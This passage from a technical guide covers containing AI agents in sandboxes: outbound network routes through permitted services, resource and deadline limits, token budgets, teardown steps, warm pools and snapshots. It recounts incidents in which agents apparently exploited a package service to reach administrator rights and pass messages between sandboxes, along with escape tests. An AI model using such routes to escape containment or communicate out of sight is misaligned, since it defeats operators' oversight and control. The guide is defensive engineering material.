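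To misuse a storage service, an attacker needs only an account there. If a permitted service has a flaw, an attacker who takes it over can also use its connections, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that operators should judge each permitted service by what it can reach, and not only by what data could leave through it. GitLab, which makes software development tools, gives four recommendations:

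1. Block the functions that a build client never uses, such as administration and the renewal of login tokens.
2. Limit the service's own outbound connections to the package registries it serves.
3. Monitor the service and consider alerts for unusual activity, such as long connections, bulk outgoing transfers or repeated requests for missing packages.
4. Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

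GitLab published this advice on August 12, two weeks before OpenAI's technical report, which described how the agents used the package service to communicate.

The route to administrator rights that GitLab describes relied on a token-renewal function that issued new tokens without checking the old ones' signatures, so blocking unused functions would have closed it. Blocking uploads as well would have stopped the agents' first message board, but probably not the second, which used only folder names.

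Limiting the service's own connections is the strongest of the four measures, if something outside the service enforces the limit. The public registries would still be a narrow way in, since anyone can publish a package containing instructions. Staff could close this route by filling the mirror in advance and giving it no outside connection, but agents would then have to wait for new packages.

Monitoring works only if someone acts on the alerts, as OpenAI found in June. The sandbox for a five-minute job may be gone before anyone reads the alert, so cutting its connections automatically would be more useful. Treating the service as internet-facing means expecting attacks on it, but does not remove unknown flaws.

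Together, the four measures would probably have kept the agents off the open internet, but they would not have isolated the sandboxes from each other. That requires giving each job its own copy of the service or making the shared service read-only for jobs.

The other two destinations in the example can also extend a sandbox's reach. Several model providers offer web search that runs on their own servers, so code that can reach only the model service may still be able to read the web. A proxy that inspects the contents of requests can refuse these searches. A push to the code repository may start a build on a server with open internet access.

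### The cost to agents that need the web

An agent may need to install packages, call a model or upload its result, so a sandbox with no connections is often impractical, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* acknowledges. A filtering proxy also causes problems. In METR's main proxy setup, Java programs and SSH cannot reach the permitted hosts because they ignore the proxy settings, and browsers fail on encrypted sites because they keep their own list of trusted certificates. Downloading from Hugging Face requires access to two host names besides the site's own.

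As a compromise, an operator can allow more network access during installation and remove it before the agent's code runs. Modal's *Networking and security* shows how to narrow the permitted list while a sandbox is running. The compromise works best when the operator has chosen the packages. If the agent chooses them, the network is open while a malicious package can run its installation code, so the sandbox should not yet hold any secrets or private files. A connection opened during installation may also survive the change. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy closes existing connections depends on the network plugin.

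Another option is to ask a person to approve each connection that is not on the list. NVIDIA recommends this as an occasional fallback, with a new approval each time, but warns that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

A research agent that follows search results can't work from a short list of sites. Allowing it only to fetch pages helps little, since page addresses can carry data out and any page may contain a prompt injection. Limiting what the agent could leak is safer. An operator can do the web reading in a sandbox that holds no secrets or private files and cannot reach internal systems, and make the code changes in another that has no web access and can connect only to a few listed destinations. The text passed between them may still contain injected instructions, but code that follows them in the second sandbox can reach only those destinations.

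With that separation, an open default such as Vercel's is reasonable for the first sandbox. The remaining risk is mostly to other people, because a hijacked agent could attack their systems over the open connection, and they would see the traffic coming from the operator's address.

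## Resource limits, time limits and teardown

A network policy restricts where code in a sandbox can connect, but the code might still fill the machine's memory or disk until other customers' jobs fail, or mine cryptocurrency at the operator's expense. Resource limits cap how much a sandbox can use, and time limits cap how long it can run. Neither undoes changes the sandbox has already made elsewhere. Teardown deals with those by ending the sandbox and removing what belongs to it, including its credentials and any resources it created.

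### Memory, processor, processes and disk

A Docker container has no memory or processor time limits by default, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. If the host runs out of memory, the kernel kills processes, possibly including one the whole machine needs. Docker makes its own daemon less likely to be killed than the containers, but still advises operators to measure an application's needs beforehand and limit each container.

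The values below would suit a coding agent that builds and tests a medium-sized project. They are starting points for an operator to adjust after measuring real jobs.

| Resource | Example | Docker setting | Kubernetes setting | Effect at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 GB | `--memory` and `--memory-swap` | `limits.memory` | The kernel kills a process in the container |
| Processor | 2 cores | `--cpus` | `limits.cpu` | The container runs more slowly |
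| Processes | 2,048 | `--pids-limit` | `podPidsLimit`, on each node | New processes fail to start |
| Disk | 10 GB | `--storage-opt size` | `limits.ephemeral-storage` | Writes fail in Docker, and Kubernetes evicts the pod |
| Time | 10 minutes | None | `activeDeadlineSeconds` | Kubernetes ends the job |

Several of these settings do less than their names suggest. If only `--memory` is set to 4 GB, the container can use another 4 GB of swap (disk space used as slower memory) if the host has it. Setting `--memory-swap` to 4 GB as well prevents this. Docker's `--cpu-shares` option only sets priorities between containers when the processors are busy, so a sandbox alone on a quiet host could use every core.

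Disk limits have the most gaps. Docker notes that the size option on `overlay2`, a common Docker storage driver, works only if the host's disk uses the XFS file system with project quotas turned on. Many Linux servers use a different file system. The option also limits only the container's own file system, so an agent can still fill the host's disk through a mounted workspace. An agent can also fill the disk by printing output, because Docker's default logging saves everything a container prints to a file on the host without a size limit. An operator can cap the log and put workspaces on a separate partition.

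A program that keeps starting copies of itself can exhaust a host's process IDs while using little memory or processor time. Kubernetes' *Process ID Limits And Reservations* gives the example of a node with 262,144 process IDs and fewer than 250 pods, where a limit of 1,000 per pod leaves at least 12,000 for the system. The limit is set on the node, and by default a pod can start any number of processes, according to Tenable's *4.2.13 Ensure that a limit is set on pod PIDs*.

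When agents share nodes with trusted software, a node-wide process limit low enough for the agents may be too low for everything else. Kubernetes' *KEP-6063* proposes a limit for each pod, partly to support agent sandboxes. In its example, agent pods are limited to 2,048 processes on a node that allows 4,096. A pod's limit could be lower than the node's but not higher. The proposal targets a first version in Kubernetes 1.38, switched off by default. Kubernetes (2026) released version 1.37 in August, so for now operators who want different limits have to run agents on separate nodes.

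Processor limits curb hidden computation but don't detect it. A sandbox with two cores can use at most ten minutes of processor time in a five-minute job. That is worth little to a cryptocurrency miner, but a thousand such jobs a day could yield almost 167 hours. High processor use is a poor warning sign because compiling a large project can look much the same. Operators therefore also need to cap the sandboxes' combined processor use, for example with a quota on a Kubernetes namespace. Default-deny networking probably hinders a miner more, because a miner has to send its results over the network.

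None of these limits protects data. Most of them rely on control groups, a kernel feature that, according to Docker, guards only against resource exhaustion. The limits also don't prevent a failed kernel exploit from crashing the machine, as some did in the container escape tests.

A sandbox's limits do not apply to a sibling container that it starts through the host's daemon. By default the sibling has no limits, so a sandbox capped at two cores could start one that uses every core on the host. Running the daemon inside a microVM avoids this problem, because all the containers it starts share the memory and processors that the operator gave the microVM.

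### Deadlines and token budgets

A deadline limits how long an agent can keep trying to escape its sandbox or misuse what it can reach. A token budget limits how much the model can read and write in that time, and in the escape tests, success rose steadily with the number of tokens.

An operator needs both a deadline and a token budget. A script the model has already written uses no tokens while it runs, and neither does a malicious package, so only the deadline stops them. A fast model can make many attempts within ten minutes, which only the budget limits. The model service or the credential broker has to count the tokens, because code in the sandbox could alter a counter there.

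Docker has no setting for how long a container may run. Its `--stop-timeout` option only sets how long Docker waits after asking a container to stop before killing it. The software that launches the sandbox therefore has to enforce the deadline. If that software crashes, the sandbox keeps running, so a separate program should regularly check for overdue containers.

Kubernetes lets operators set a deadline for a Job, which is a task that runs in one or more pods. The deadline field, `activeDeadlineSeconds`, exists on both the Job and its pod template, and the Kubernetes documentation warns operators to set it at the right level. The Job's deadline covers the whole task, including retries, while the pod template's deadline covers a single pod, so each replacement pod gets a new one.

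A Kubernetes Job retries a failed pod up to six times by default, so an agent whose escape attempt crashes its container could get up to seven attempts. With a ten-minute deadline on each pod and a budget of 200,000 tokens for each attempt, the task could run for over an hour and use 1.4 million tokens. In the escape tests, a crash counted as the end of the agent's chances. An operator can make that true by setting `backoffLimit` to zero, but legitimate jobs that fail for an unrelated reason then need a person or another program to restart them.

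### Lifecycle settings in Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project that manages pods for uses such as AI agents. It creates, pauses and deletes sandboxes but, according to Kubernetes' *Overview*, leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata Containers. It includes an absolute shutdown time because agents can behave unpredictably, according to Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025).

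An operator has to set that time, called `shutdownTime`, or the sandbox runs until someone deletes it. The project has another timer, `ttlSecondsAfterFinished`, which starts when the work finishes. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* explains that this timer never fires under the default restart policy, because Kubernetes restarts the container each time it exits and the work never counts as finished. The page calls the result "zombie sandboxes" and recommends the `Never` policy for short, single tasks, and `OnFailure` with a shutdown time for longer coding sessions.

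Those recommendations are about cost and reliability, but security is a reason to set `shutdownTime` for short tasks too, because hostile code can avoid the other timer under any restart policy by not exiting.

Kubernetes' *Runtime API* says that when a sandbox reaches its shutdown time, the project deletes the pod but keeps the sandbox's record in the cluster, along with any storage volumes created for the sandbox. This is the default policy, `Retain`. Setting `shutdownPolicy` to `Delete` deletes the record and the volumes too. A platform that requests sandboxes from a pool uses a separate object, a claim. The claim's default policy is also called `Retain`, but it keeps only the claim and deletes the sandbox.

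Another setting, `failedPodPolicy`, can replace a failed pod with a new one that has the same identity and storage. This helps a long session survive a node failure, but the new pod also gets any files an attacker planted on the storage volume. By default, the failed pod is left in place. Sandboxes created from a template start without a Kubernetes service account token unless the operator requests one, which is safer than Kubernetes' own default.

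### Teardown in order

Before teardown begins, the platform should collect the job's results, because the agent may need its credentials to upload them. It can then work through these steps:

1. **Stop issuing credentials to the run.** The broker and the role service should refuse further requests from it. If the platform revoked the old credentials first, code in the sandbox could simply fetch new ones.
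2. **Revoke the credentials that still work.** These may include repository tokens, registry logins and cloud sessions, which an administrator can cut off by changing the role. If a service cannot revoke a token early, the platform should record when it expires and watch for its use until then.
3. **End the processes.** Docker and Kubernetes normally ask a container to stop and then wait, usually for 10 and 30 seconds, before forcing it. Hostile code can use that time, so a suspicious run should get none.
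4. **Delete the storage.** Docker's `--rm` option removes the container and its unnamed volumes when the container exits. Data in a named volume remains after the container is gone, according to Docker's *Running containers*, so the platform has to delete the volume separately.
5. **Find and remove what the run created elsewhere.** This covers containers, scheduled jobs, cloud users, access keys, functions and images.
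6. **Check that the logs are complete and stored elsewhere.** The platform has to send them out during the run, to a store that the sandbox cannot change, because a crash or a forced stop may leave no time at the end.

Finding what the run created is the hardest step of teardown. Platforms often label the resources they create so they can find and delete them later, but an attacker has no reason to label a new cloud user. The cloud provider's activity log is more reliable if each run has its own role or session name, because an administrator can then list that run's logged actions. Comparing users, containers and scheduled jobs before and after the run can catch what the log missed, though on a busy system the comparison will also show changes made by other jobs.

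The platform can avoid most of this search by preventing the run from creating such things. Few operators could repeat a clean-up like OpenAI's in July after every five-minute job.

A service outside the sandbox should run the procedure and look for all of a job's pods, not just the one it has on record. The Kubernetes documentation warns that even a Job set to run a single pod once may sometimes start the same program twice. In Agent Sandbox, the `DeleteForeground` policy helps with the third step by keeping the claim visible until its sandbox and pod have ended. The service can wait for the claim to disappear before it deletes shared storage or reports the job as closed.

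### What a five-minute run leaves behind

Suppose an agent works for five minutes in a Docker container. It can write to a project folder and a shared skills folder, access the host's Docker daemon and use a cloud role that can create users. An attacker takes over the agent during the job, and the platform then deletes the container.

| What the run left | Does deletion remove it? | What else is needed |
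|---|---|---|
| Temporary file in the container | Yes | Nothing, unless a snapshot or a volume holds a copy |
| Process in the container | Yes | Nothing, unless a snapshot saved it |
| Git hook in the mounted workspace | No | Delete the hook and check the other files that run automatically |
| Altered script in the shared skills folder | No | Restore a trusted copy, then check sandboxes that used the folder |
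| Sibling container | No | Delete it through the daemon, then rebuild the host |
| New cloud user | No | Delete the user and its keys, then check the log for what it did |
| Copied token | No | Revoke it, or wait for it to expire, and check its use |

The first two rows apply only if the platform deletes the container. A stopped Docker container keeps its files, including any changes, when it is started again. Docker Sandboxes also keeps installed packages and images in its microVM across restarts, according to Docker's *Security model*, so restarting an agent there does not give it a clean environment.

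The Git hook is easy to overlook because it sits in a folder that the developer wants to keep. Cloning a repository does not copy Git hooks, so this one endangers only people who use the same workspace. Agent products have their own hooks, which developers can define in project files, and cloning does copy those files. NVIDIA points out that one poisoned file of this kind can affect everyone who clones the project.

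NVIDIA's remedy is to block the agent from changing such files anywhere, including in the workspace, with no option for the user to approve the change. Nobody then has to search for altered files afterwards. The block also stops the agent from doing some ordinary work, such as setting up a project's checks, which a developer would have to do by hand. Working on a private copy is less restrictive, but someone still has to review the build files before using the result.

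A writable skills folder can spread an attack beyond the run. Docker says that all sandboxes sharing the folder, even those that can only read it, belong to the same trust boundary because they use whatever a sandbox with write access put there. Changing the access mode later doesn't affect existing sandboxes until the user recreates them.

If the sibling container changed the host, deleting the container is not enough, so the safe course is to rebuild the host. Rebuilding is easy for a temporary virtual machine but a serious nuisance on a developer's laptop.

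### Warm pools, snapshots and caches

A new sandbox may contain old state. To save start-up time, many platforms prepare sandboxes in advance and assign one when a job arrives. Google says this arrangement, called a warm pool, brings Agent Sandbox's start-up time below a second.

A pool is reasonably safe if it never takes back a used sandbox. In Agent Sandbox, a claimed sandbox leaves the pool for good and the pool creates a replacement. A platform that cleans and reuses sandboxes depends on the cleaning to remove everything an attacker hid.

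Sandboxes waiting in a pool can also be out of date. If an operator fixes a vulnerable package in the template while 20 sandboxes are waiting, Agent Sandbox's default update strategy, `OnReplenish`, leaves those 20 in the pool, so the next 20 jobs may still get the vulnerable package. The `Recreate` strategy immediately replaces waiting sandboxes, but not those that jobs have already claimed.

Per-job secrets work badly with pools of pre-started sandboxes. A job that passes its own environment variables gets a newly started sandbox, because variables can't be added to a running pod. A team that wants the fast start might put one shared key in the template, which would give every job the same long-lived secret. A credential broker avoids this choice because the sandbox needs no secret of its own.

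A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's state, from which a platform can start or resume sandboxes. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* states that a full snapshot on Google's Kubernetes service includes the processes and their memory, the container's files, and temporary files held only in memory. If an attacker's program was running when the platform took the snapshot, it will be running again after the restore. Google's service closes the program's outside connections, but the program can open new ones if the network policy allows them.

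Restoring a sandbox from a snapshot also restores the secrets in its memory. Google Cloud tells users to recreate keys and certificates after a restore and warns that it cannot reliably replace old environment variables, because programs hold copies of them in memory. Random number seeds also need to be recreated, because two sandboxes started from one snapshot with the same seed may generate the same secret values.

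The safest snapshot for starting new jobs is one taken before any secret or agent-written code enters the sandbox. A snapshot for resuming a paused agent has to keep the agent's state, so the platform has to treat it as part of the original sandbox and delete it during teardown. Google's service can also save only the files, which leaves out processes and their memory but keeps any altered program on the disk.

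Caches of packages, build results and images carry less state but reach more jobs, since one tampered entry can affect every later job that uses it. Giving sandboxes read-only access prevents this, and a trusted build service can fill the cache instead. An operator can also request an image by its checksum, which identifies its exact contents, instead of by a name that someone could point at a different image.

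### Deleting quickly and keeping evidence

Deleting a sandbox quickly shortens an attacker's access, but it also destroys the files and memory that an investigator would want. Kubernetes keeps a finished Job's pods by default so that people can read their logs. An operator can set a delay after which Kubernetes deletes the pods, or set it to zero to delete them immediately.

Keeping a finished pod so that its logs can be read later is a security risk, because a service account token copied from it during the job could keep working until someone deletes the pod. Sending the logs to a separate system during the run lets the operator delete the pod as soon as the job ends.

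Logs may show that a program ran but not what it held in memory or which file it changed before deleting itself. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, points to a wider gap in a sandbox scoring scheme published in March 2026. The scheme has a layer for resource limits but none for what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop, automatic credential replacement or a plan for investigators. The article adds that OpenAI and Hugging Face needed weeks to examine the July attack. Coder has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is real, and an operator who chose a sandbox by its score would have to plan for containment failure separately.

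A platform can delete an ordinary run as soon as its results and logs are saved. If a run triggers an alert, for example by repeatedly attempting refused connections or trying to reach the metadata service, the platform can revoke its credentials, cut its network access and save a snapshot before deleting it. Software has to make this decision, because a person will seldom read the alert in time. The software will miss attacks that trigger no alert, leaving only the logs as evidence.

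In Agent Sandbox, all sandboxes from one template share a network policy, and changes to it also apply to sandboxes that are already running. Editing that policy is the quickest way to cut network access, which is useful if the template itself is at fault. If only one run is suspicious, a separate policy for its pod would leave the other jobs unaffected, but this requires a network plugin that supports explicit denials.

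The snapshot contains any secrets that were in memory. It leaves out attached storage volumes and open outside connections, so investigators also need copies of the volumes and the network logs. By default, Google's service starts new pods from the latest snapshot that matches their configuration. A snapshot saved as evidence could therefore be used to start the next customer's sandbox, including the attacker's program. The operator should copy the snapshot to restricted storage, remove the original from the snapshots the service can restore, and set a date for deleting the copy.
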